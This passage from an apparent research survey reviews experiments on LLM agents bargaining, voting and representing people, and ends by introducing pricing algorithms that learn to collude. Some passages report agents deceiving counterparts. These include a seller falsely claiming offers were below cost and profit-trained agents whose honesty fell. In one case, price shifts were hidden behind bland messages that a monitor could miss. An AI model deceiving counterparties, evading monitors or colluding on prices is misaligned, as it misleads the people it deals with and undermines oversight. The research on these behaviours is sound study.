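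CT-Bench's instructions described each model as a selfish agent that cared only about its own score, which also shaped the results. A company's purchasing agent usually has broader instructions, such as keeping a supplier's goodwill, and might cooperate more readily without a contract. Despite the selfish instructions, the two Llama models often agreed to trades that brought them no benefit.

Most comparisons rest on few games. CoopEval repeated each combination only three times, and its averages vary widely between the four dilemmas, so the gap between repetition and mediators is much less certain than the gap between contracts and no remedy. CT-Bench ran most models once per board and contract type. When Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times, the share of games in which both players finished varied by 10 percentage points with natural-language contracts and by 4 without a contract,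 but the ranking of the contract types stayed the same.

Finally, players in CT-Bench normally knew the payoffs, because each could see the other's chips and best route, and so how badly the other needed help. Wyse and colleagues hid this information in one set of negotiations over points contracts between copies of GPT-4.1. On boards where only one player needed help, the stronger player secured a net 12.9 points when both could see everything, but only 5.1 when this information was hidden from both.

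## Experiments on bargaining with private information

Researchers have tested how much surplus private information destroys by having a buyer and a seller haggle over a price when neither can see the other's limit. This situation is simpler than the one in CT-Bench, which Wyse and colleagues did not design to measure that loss.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers need to know the buyer's and seller's reservation prices to tell which failed deals would have benefited them both. In an experiment, they can assign these prices themselves and calculate the surplus exactly.

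The rules must also separate binding offers from talk. If a seller's agent writes that others have paid 80, it is unclear whether the buyer can accept 80. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, used software to detect agreements in free conversation, and it counted 3 of 30 negotiations as failures. When they read the transcripts, they found that two of the three had ended in agreement. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by giving agents separate commands for making an offer, answering one and sending a message.

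Experiments should include some pairs of traders who have nothing to gain from a deal, because otherwise an agent that accepts every offer gets a perfect deal rate.

Finally, researchers need to know what theory predicts for the game the agents play. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem implies that some worthwhile trades must fail when the two sides' possible values overlap, so a deal rate of 90% could be excellent in one game and poor in another. None of the bargaining experiments below meets all four conditions.

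### When only one side knows the other's limit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models bargain over ten cheap goods. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's reservation price was equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10, and the buyer's anywhere from $2.10 to $3.00. The models played up to six rounds of the sealed-offer game, which sets the price halfway between the two offers, and stopped once they traded. Each offer came with a message.

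Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself under four conditions: both agents knew both reservation prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's price knew the range it came from. Each model completed 80 trials per condition, and 97.5% to 100% of them ended in a deal. The table shows average shares of the available surplus, with failed talks counted as zero.

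| Model | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, only seller informed | Seller's share, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

The uninformed agent took the larger share in every case. Miceli-Barone and colleagues expected the opposite, because a seller who knows that the buyer will pay $2.90 can hold out for nearly that much. They suggest that the uninformed agents opened with demanding offers and the informed agents moved towards those offers.

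The conflict with theory is weaker than it looks, because the prediction comes from games in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer or strategically delays agreement. The sealed-offer game has many equilibria, some of which favour the uninformed side. Even so, the informed agents had a useful advantage, yet did worse than when both sides were informed.

The informed agents also tried to mislead. GPT-5.2, which could see both reservation prices, rated their honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding facts without lying, and 4 meant being helpful even against their own interest. Informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. In one trial, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a reservation price of $1.29 described $1.95 as a "fair price".

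GPT-5.2 also rated the uninformed agents' credulity on a scale from 0 (ignoring every claim) to 4 (trusting fully even against their own interest). Their average scores ranged from 2.25 to 2.69, slightly above the midpoint. When neither side knew the other's price, the Anthropic and OpenAI models all scored below 2.

These ratings come from a single judge, which was also one of the five bargainers. They also can't show whether misleading the other side increases a model's payoff. Each model played both roles against itself, so its average payoff was bound to be close to half the surplus, however honest it was.

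The high deal rates are weak evidence about the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit, because the buyer's value was always above the seller's and all the agents knew it. The experiment tests how agents divide that surplus. In rice, a fixed price of $2.10 would have completed every trade.

### Training an agent for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if the talks failed. They trained the buyer alone, the seller alone, or both together, using two training methods for each.

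Training only the buyer, against a seller who didn't know the buyer's limit, lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus and the buyer's honesty rating by 0.35 points. Training only the seller raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the method, and lowered the seller's honesty rating by up to 0.72 points. In the more aggressive result, the average price was higher than the untrained buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average by trading.

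A change in price only moves money between buyer and seller, but the total surplus falls when worthwhile deals fail. This happened when a single model learned to play both roles. The trained pair agreed on prices that mostly favoured the seller and closed fewer deals than the untrained pair. When only one side was informed, total surplus fell by up to 14% of what was available. In one such condition, the seller gained 15% of the surplus on average and the buyer lost 22%.

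The reward had no term for deception, so the fall in honesty came from pursuing profit. But the jointly trained agents did most of their damage through their offers. In one published example, the messages were almost the same bland pleasantries before and after training, while the prices moved beyond what the other side could accept. A monitor that read only the messages could miss this change.

It is less clear how much of this would happen in a real market. The training used one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the one-sided runs, the opponent never learned to respond, whereas a real firm that kept losing money to a trained seller would presumably change its agent.

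### When no deal should be made

Bergemann and colleagues included cases in which agents should walk away. They ran 15,000 negotiations among five models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and each pairing bargained over the same 600 second-hand and retail goods. The buyer's reservation price was above the seller's in 400 cases and below it in 200, and the agents did not know which kind of case they were in. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then alternated offers for up to ten rounds.

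The next table covers the cases with something to gain. The surplus shares count only completed deals.

| Model | Deals as buyer | Share as buyer | Deals as seller | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 47% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 45% | 92% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 34% | 95% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 35% | 92% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 95% | 58% |

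Bargaining harder did not lead to fewer deals. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took the largest share as both buyer and seller, and it also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, compared with about twice for the others, and then made large concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it took the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

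Where no deal could benefit both sides, most agents walked away. On average, buyers accepted a loss in at most 0.4% of these cases, and sellers in 0% to 2.3%, depending on the model. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of the cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. In each of these trades, the object went to someone who valued it less than its owner did, yet an experiment that counted only agreements would have recorded the trade as a success.

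The prompts probably kept these rates down. They told agents to calculate their payoff before accepting and gave negotiating advice, such as to open aggressively. A firm that deployed a model with shorter instructions might see more errors. All five models also date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them with stronger ones.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two sizes of Qwen3 in two stages. First, the models learned to imitate bargaining by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus in completed deals, but usually reduced the number of deals. When the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Before training, it took 39% of the surplus per deal, so it would have needed about 78% afterwards to earn as much.

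The second stage, reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, raised the larger seller's deal rate to 99%, but its share per deal fell back to 40%. The smaller model also became worse at refusing bad deals. When it was selling to GPT-4.1 and had nothing to gain from a deal, it accepted a loss in 4% of cases before any training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it had not trained against, the rate reached 6.5%.

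The reward explains much of this. Its profit component was zero whether the agent walked away or accepted a loss, and positive when the agent made a profitable deal. The agent therefore had a reason to close deals but little reason to check whether they were good. Bergemann and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for trading at a loss, which would make a loss score lower than walking away.

### Comparison with people on eBay

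eBay's Best Offer feature lets buyers and sellers alternate offers in much the same way. Backus and colleagues published a study in 2020 of more than 25 million of these negotiations. As Bergemann and colleagues summarise it, more patient buyers got lower prices, experienced traders captured more surplus, and the two sides' offers moved towards each other over time. People also bargained differently over cheap and expensive goods, because haggling takes time and effort whatever the item is worth.

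The language models show some of the same patterns. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained for the fewest rounds and got the smallest share of the surplus, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which bargained for longer, got nearly twice as much. Flash also did better on expensive goods, taking 30% of the surplus when its reservation price was in the top fifth and 17% when it was in the bottom fifth. The time spent haggling can't explain this, because the simulation did not penalize delay. Bergemann and colleagues think a larger surplus leaves more room for mistakes. The best models took similar shares at all price levels.

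Green and Plunkett (2022) trained neural-network agents on eBay data. The agents did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. Skilled haggling therefore looks similar in people and machines, at least when they are bargaining only over price.

The eBay records are much less useful for measuring waste. They show what a buyer offered but not the most she would have paid, so we can't tell from them which failed negotiations could have produced a worthwhile trade. eBay traders can also buy or sell elsewhere and have ratings to protect, whereas the models had no outside options and no memory of earlier negotiations.

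### Unavoidable losses and poor play

The reservation prices show that a missed trade would have been worthwhile, but not that better bargaining could have secured it. To find out how much loss to expect, one can calculate the theoretical limit from the ranges the researchers used.

About three-fifths of the goods in Bergemann and colleagues' catalogue came from Craigslist. For an item advertised at $200, the seller's reservation price was equally likely to lie anywhere between $60 and $90, and the buyer's anywhere between $40 and $210. These ranges overlap, so the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out full efficiency, but a fixed price of $90 would come close. Every seller would accept it, and so would every buyer who valued the item above $90. It would miss 11% of the worthwhile trades, but those trades offer only small gains, so it would still capture 98% of the surplus, compared with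 about 99% for the best possible procedure.

The agents missed only about 6% of worthwhile trades across all the goods. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits what parties can achieve in equilibrium, because agents that concede more than they need to can complete more deals. The agents may still have captured no more surplus than the fixed price would, since missing a gain of $1 lowers the deal rate as much as missing a gain of $100.

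Comparing the models gives clearer evidence of poor play. As buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the worthwhile deals and o3 missed 2%. Both faced the same sellers, goods and reservation prices, so private information alone can't explain the gap.

### A benchmark for the same game

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compare LLM agents' behavior with an equilibrium of the game they play. A retailer buys stock from a supplier, and the two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60. The retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the supplier thinks both levels are equally likely. The retailer and supplier alternate offers for up to ten rounds.

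Each agent's profit shrinks with every round by a factor given in the prompt. If the factor is 0.9 for both agents, an agreement in the third round is worth 81% as much as the same agreement in the first. In equilibrium, the agents always agree within two rounds.

The full programme ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table covers the main set of 2,160, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. "Baseline" means each company's weakest model in the study.

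| | Average rounds | Possible profit achieved, ignoring delay | Possible profit achieved, counting delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

After accounting for delay, the agents achieved 66.2% of the possible profit on average. The parties would lose 3.6 percentage points even in equilibrium, and the other 30 points of the loss come from how the agents played. Stronger models found better contracts and avoided losses, but they took longer, so they did no better when delay reduced profits.

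A designer could avoid even the predicted 3.6-point loss by having the retailer, which has the private information, make the first offer. The equilibrium loses nothing when the retailer opens and about 7% when the supplier does. But the agents gained almost nothing from the better order, achieving 66.7% when the retailer opened and 65.8% when the supplier did.

The size of the loss depends on how much delay harms the parties. Language models can exchange offers in seconds, so taking three rounds instead of one may matter very little to a firm unless a person has to approve each offer. If delay does no harm, the loss is only 4.6%. The study has no cases in which the parties should refuse every contract, so it tests whether agents avoid bad terms but not whether they can recognise when no contract is worth accepting.

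The stated cost of delay also largely determined who gained, explaining 90% of the variation that the experiment's main factors produced in how the agents divided the profit. Liang and Xu point out that a firm can therefore instruct its agent to act more patient than the firm is. However, each agent in the experiment knew the other's patience for certain, whereas a claim to be patient in a real negotiation would be cheap talk.

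The buyers' share of the profit also depended on the model. When the same model played both sides, buyers got an average of 70% with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's.

### Changing what the agents know

Another way to separate the causes is to remove the private information. If agents know everything and still fail to trade, private information can't be the reason. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

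In the bargaining game, each agent knew its own reservation price and was told the other agent's exact price, only whether a worthwhile deal existed, or nothing more. A worthwhile deal existed for every pair. But the prompt described both prices as equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 100, so an agent with no further information had reason to think a deal might be impossible. Some of these agents' failures to reach a deal may therefore reflect the misleading prompt.

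When different models bargained with each other over a surplus of 15 or less, all six pairings did better with exact information than when they knew only that a deal was possible. This fits the theory, in which private information mainly prevents the trades with the smallest gains. When the surplus was above 35, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 did worse with exact information.

The score in these comparisons combines agreement with fairness. It is 1 for an equal split, 0.36 for a 90 to 10 split and 0 for no deal, so a lower score can reflect a less equal split rather than a failure to agree. When GPT-5.1 bargained with itself and could exchange four messages, exact information raised its agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the average score among agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. When it could exchange only two messages, an informed seller who made the single offer took 97% of the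 surplus, close to the theoretical prediction for a take-it-or-leave-it offer when the values are known.

Exact information led to far more waste in a double auction. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price, and the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. A matched pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the ask. The table compares agents that knew how the others' values ranked with agents that knew every value exactly.

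| Model | Possible gains achieved, rankings known | Possible gains achieved, exact values known |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

Nine of the ten models did worse with exact values. The auction nearly always matched the right buyers and sellers, but the buyers bid less than the sellers asked. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and a seller values it at 40. If both know this, the buyer may bid 45 and the seller ask 85, each hoping that the other will give way. They then miss a gain of 50, although neither lacks any information. They fail to coordinate because many prices would suit both and a sealed auction gives them no chance to adjust.

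More information can still help when good trades are hard to find. In another game, two agents swapped several kinds of goods. With two kinds, knowing exact values reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten kinds, it helped nine of the ten models.

Who receives the information also matters. Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values to a mediator, which proposed a trade that each agent could accept or reject. With the four models they tested, the resulting trades came close to the maximum total gain. But the researchers supplied the true values, so the experiment does not test whether principals would report them honestly.

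### False claims and bad acceptances

In one conversation from the same study, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a reservation price of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had one of 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. Each time, the seller falsely replied that the offer was below its cost. In its private reasoning, the seller had calculated a profit of 2.6 at a price of 25 but decided to push for more. The buyer, in its own reasoning, inferred from the false claim that the seller's cost was probably above 25. The seller mistakenly rejected the last offer when no further messages were possible, and both got nothing.

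Theory predicts the bluff, because a seller has a reason to overstate its cost, but it does not predict the final rejection. The offer of 26 would have given the seller 3.6, and the seller could gain nothing by refusing it in a one-off negotiation. Private information shaped the earlier offers, but the deal failed because the seller played poorly. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example does not prove that the false claim changed the buyer's behaviour or that the seller intended to deceive.

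Some agents made the opposite mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 8 of 90 negotiations when it had no information about the other side's price, and in 5 of 90 when it was told only that a deal was possible. It never did so when it had exact information. In one case, a buyer with a reservation price of 41.4 accepted a price of 55. In 11 of the 13 cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should reject the offer.

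The experiment's software blocked all 13 trades. The check only has to compare the price with the agent's reservation price, so a firm could run it in its own systems without revealing that limit to the marketplace. It would also have stopped the sales at a loss to o3, but it can't stop an agent from wrongly refusing a worthwhile deal.

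## Experiments on combining preferences and votes

A group may vote to establish a fact or to settle a conflict. If five agents vote on whether a supplier broke its contract, there is a right answer, and researchers can count how often the majority finds it. If the agents of five firms vote on how long a marketplace should hold payments, the firms want different things, so researchers need another measure, such as whether the firms accept the result or whether each agent voted as its firm would have.

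### Majorities and shared errors

The Condorcet jury theorem explains how a majority can be more accurate than its members. Suppose voters choose between two answers, and each is right with the same probability, which is above one half. If their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time among three voters, 75% among 11 and 98% among 101. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

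AI models that learned from similar text may not make independent errors. Suppose each model is right 95% of the time on three-quarters of questions but only 35% of the time on the rest, which contain a misleading detail. Each model is then right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote among a very large number of these models gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right only about 75% of the time, less often than any single model.

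*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, so using the best model from each of several companies may add less independence than it seems.

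Comparing the models with random choice exaggerates how much they have in common, because exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer that would also attract people. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter comparison that allows for each model's habit of favouring certain options. On 46 hard questions, it found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident errors, but one of the tests used only 12 questions and its result was not statistically significant. Shared errors can still make a majority vote choose the wrong answer, whatever their cause.

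If four of ten models answer a question correctly and the other six split evenly among three wrong options, the right answer wins by 4 votes to 2. If the six all choose the same wrong option, the right answer loses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A vote may still be useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best.

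### Voting or talking until everyone agrees

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tried to vary only the rule a group of agents uses to decide. Three agents discussed a question. They all ran the same small Llama 3 model but had different expert roles. Under three consensus rules, they talked until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed on an answer. Under four voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers. The table shows average scores out of 100.

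| Task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Specialist knowledge (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8 points on average, and voting suits reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2. The second conclusion is weak because two-thirds of voting's lead comes from the murder mysteries, where the small model often failed to follow its instructions under the consensus rules, and the large gap did not recur with a bigger version of Llama 3. The agents also talked for longer under the voting rules, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4 under consensus.

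The voting averages exclude approval voting, which CoopEval used for choosing contracts. Agents could approve any number of answers and often approved nearly all of them, so 59% of discussions ended in a tie with no decision. A designer who wants agents to choose among several acceptable options may need a rule that forces agents to rank them.

Limiting communication between the agents had a clearer benefit. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average when each agent had to draft its own answer before seeing the others'. It rose by 7.4 points when agents could see one another's answers after each round but could not exchange messages. Extra rounds of discussion slightly reduced accuracy. This fits the jury theorem, because agents that talk before answering tend to adopt the first speaker's answer, including any mistakes. But with the bigger model, group discussion seldom beat a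 single agent reasoning step by step. Both models date from 2024.

### The Habermas Machine

A group whose members want different things may still look for a statement that most of them can endorse, even though a vote among them cannot be right or wrong. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024, uses language models to look for such a statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model reads each member's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as if the members had voted, and shows them the winner. The members then write criticisms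 of it, and the system drafts and selects again.

The Schulze method is one way to combine the rankings. It compares options two at a time by majority. If the majorities form a cycle, it also counts indirect wins, which are only as strong as the narrowest majority in the chain. In the earlier example with 23 voters, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A. B therefore has an indirect win over A, through C, with a strength of 13. This is stronger than A's direct win of 12, so B comes first.

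*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of three to five people in the UK who followed this procedure. In the 2024 experiments, people also ranked some of the statements, and the developers used these rankings to train the model that made the predictions. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, but the machine took seconds rather than the minutes mediators needed. Statements revised to take account of criticisms won more approval than the first versions, and groups ended less divided than they began. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election mattered most.

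The same team repeated the study with a demographically representative UK sample and got similar results. An independent replication would be stronger evidence, especially if the groups had to live with the outcome.

The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but its statements after the criticisms gave minority views more than proportional weight. This may help a group to compromise. It could also reward participants who exaggerate their criticisms, though people with nothing at stake have little reason to do so.

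Critics question both the aim and the method of the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with letting people reason freely together. On Volpe's reading, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas never wanted to steer discussion towards consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants cannot talk to one another directly. The experiments measured approval and agreement, so their results don't resolve either concern. People can approve of a statement because it is too vague to offend anyone.

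In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem on a public platform where AI agents write opinions and rank statements for their users. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten discussions, with two language models as judges. The platform's method, which uses the Schulze count, produced the statements that best represented the agents' views. But the judges gave these statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how concretely a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

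Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both highly representative and highly specific, but the apparent trade-off comes mainly from one of the two judges. Each judge compared every statement with a standard draft from each agent's point of view. One judge preferred the specific statement to the draft in 26% of its clear verdicts and the Schulze winner in 62%, while the other preferred them in 87% and 93%.

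### Letting the public choose a model's rules

Someone must also decide whose views shape the model itself. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project sought the public's views in a project named Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform that groups participants by how they vote. The organisers favoured rules with support across the groups, much as Community Notes on the social network X favours notes rated helpful by users who usually disagree. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes, and the two had similar language and mathematical skills.

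The trial showed that a developer can turn public votes into a working model. It is weaker evidence that the model behaves as the voters wanted, because a test of stereotypes doesn't measure whether they approve of its behaviour. The organisers also had to edit the proposals into rules suitable for training, which gave them some influence over the result. And a list of popular rules may not determine what the model should do when two of them conflict. Edelman and colleagues argue that written principles give a model no reliable way to reason about new situations, so developers have to keep patching vague principles.

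*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI policy, with agents that can take part on people's behalf. It compares three procedures: a person joins a group chat, an AI agent argues for that person's views, or a single agent writes a policy without any input. Participants rate their satisfaction and say whether their agent represented them accurately. The third procedure is a useful control, because if people are just as satisfied with a policy nobody contributed to, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the other procedures represented them. But the other members of the group chat were AI agents imitating people, so the study does not compare delegation with a real public meeting.

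### Do AI delegates represent people faithfully?

Jarrett and colleagues propose calling a delegate faithful if putting it in its principal's place leads to equally good outcomes on average, even if it uses different words. This definition is sensible for a group of four, but in a group of a thousand a delegate could vote wrongly every time without changing a result, so researchers also need to compare individual ballots.

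Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, gave six language models the traits and opinions of real voters and asked the models to vote as those people would. The elections included three US national elections and a 2023 vote in the Swiss city of Aarau on which local projects to fund. The models' choices matched the voters' 84.5% of the time in the US elections. In Aarau, which offered many more options, they matched 28% of the time in a hypothetical vote and 6% in the real one. A simpler neural network trained to predict votes from the same traits did slightly better than the language models.

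In Aarau, the AI and human voters' overall results matched much better than their individual ballots, especially under proportional rules. One such rule, the method of equal shares, divides the budget equally among voters and lets each voter's share pay only for projects she voted for. Under this rule and a similar one, the AI and human outcomes matched about 70% of the time, well above the figure for funding the most popular projects. Majumdar and colleagues see this as a reason to let AI delegates vote for people who would otherwise abstain. But it also shows that a collective result can look right while most delegates misrepresent their principals. A voter whose delegate chose the wrong projects may still object, even if another delegate's opposite mistake cancels out the effect on the result.

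Average accuracy can also be high when AI copies of people fail to capture how those people differ. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares people with their AI copies in 19 studies, and measures both how close each copy's answers come to its person's and whether the copies differ from one another as the people do. Suppose half the people answer 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and half answer 5. If every copy answers 4, each is one point off, which counts as 75% accuracy, but the copies' answers are no help in telling who holds which view.

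Habermolt's agents show signs of this problem. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the texts are as alike as possible. Opinions that agents wrote from their stored notes about users averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the users who completed them may already have had more distinctive views.

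Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 whose agents ran on the platform ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but some may never have looked at what their agents wrote. People may also be poor judges of their delegates. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects could delegate to an agent that followed their written instructions or to one that inferred their preferences from their choices. When one agent was more accurate, 56% of subjects picked it, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. Asking people whether their agent represents them well is therefore a weak test unless researchers also compare the agent's choices with the person's own.

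Discussion makes it harder for a delegate to represent its principal faithfully, because the delegate would have to change its mind when the principal would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the records of participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberation on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. Agents that debated did not consistently match the real panel better than agents that reasoned alone. The researchers gave each agent only basic facts such as age, sex, province, occupation and party, so a delegate that had interviewed its principal might do better.

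Researchers also disagree about what fidelity should mean. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that most tests reward an agent for voting as its principal would, whereas a trustee votes for what it judges to be the principal's long-term interest. A trustee may serve a badly informed principal better, but it is much harder to check, because a vote that differs from the principal's wishes could be good judgement or a mistake.

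### Do agents vote strategically?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that voters can sometimes gain by lying, but there is very little evidence on whether language models find and use these opportunities. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate votes with limited information, and found the Borda count fairly easy to manipulate and instant runoff fairly hard. But those networks were trained specifically for the task, while a language model voting on a firm's behalf would have to work out the manipulation from a description of the election.

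Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, found no peer-reviewed measurements of how often language models succeed at strategic voting, and designed a benchmark to provide them. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The model sees its assigned preferences, the other four ballots and the voting rule. Software then tries every possible ballot to check whether any would have given the model a better result than an honest one.

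For example, suppose each voter names one option, and the model's assigned ranking is A, B, C. Two other voters choose B and two choose C, and the rules break ties in favour of C. If the model votes honestly for A, C wins, but if it votes for B, B wins. A vote for C is dishonest but gains nothing. The benchmark counts these cases separately, because a model may be willing to manipulate but bad at it. In half the elections no lie is profitable, which tests whether a model lies needlessly. A random ballot succeeds in 22% of the elections where manipulation is possible, so a model would have to do much better than that to show skill. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published the design but not yet any results for language models.

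A dishonest vote is also hard to identify if a model's votes depend on the question's wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) had 82 models vote in a dilemma between individual and group interests. The models chose one option in 4% of trials when the wording stressed individual risk, and in 69% when a logically equivalent version stressed cooperation. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues found in *LLM Voting* that the order of the options affected how GPT-4 and Llama 2 voted. Researchers would need to repeat each election with different wordings and orders before treating an unexpected vote as strategic.

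The other experiments provide little evidence about manipulation, because their participants had few reasons to attempt it. Kaesberg's agents all had the same goal of finding the correct answer. People who discussed the voting age with the Habermas Machine could not change the law by misleading it, and Majumdar and colleagues asked their models to imitate voters, not to win. A rule that works well under these conditions could still fail when a decision moves money between firms.

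A decisive experiment would give each agent a principal with known preferences and a real payment that depends on the group's decision. Some agents would receive only their principal's preferences, while others would also be told to get the best result. The researchers would vary what the agents know about the other ballots and whether they can talk, form coalitions or register extra identities. They would record how often lying raised a principal's payment and how much it reduced everyone else's. For comparison, they would run the same elections with people and with a strategy-proof rule. They would also have to check whether the principals tell their own agents the truth. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models people who choose strategically what to reveal to the agents that represent them.

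## Evidence from deployed systems

In most of the bargaining and voting experiments, nobody outside the laboratory had a reason to attack the agents. Deployed systems attract people who search for weaknesses, sometimes for years, because they can profit from them. They also bring together far more agents than an experiment can. But researchers can't assign pricing software to half of a country's petrol stations and compare the results, and they often don't know which stations use it. Pricing is the most informative case because there are both simulations and field data on the same behaviour.

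### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Competing sellers also face a Prisoner's Dilemma. They all earn more if everyone keeps prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would keep prices high despite this incentive. Two programs sold similar products. Each chose one of 15 prices per period and could see both prices from the period before.

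The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging a certain price in a certain situation. After each period the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *α* sets how fast each program learns, and *δ* sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly pick the price with the highest estimate.

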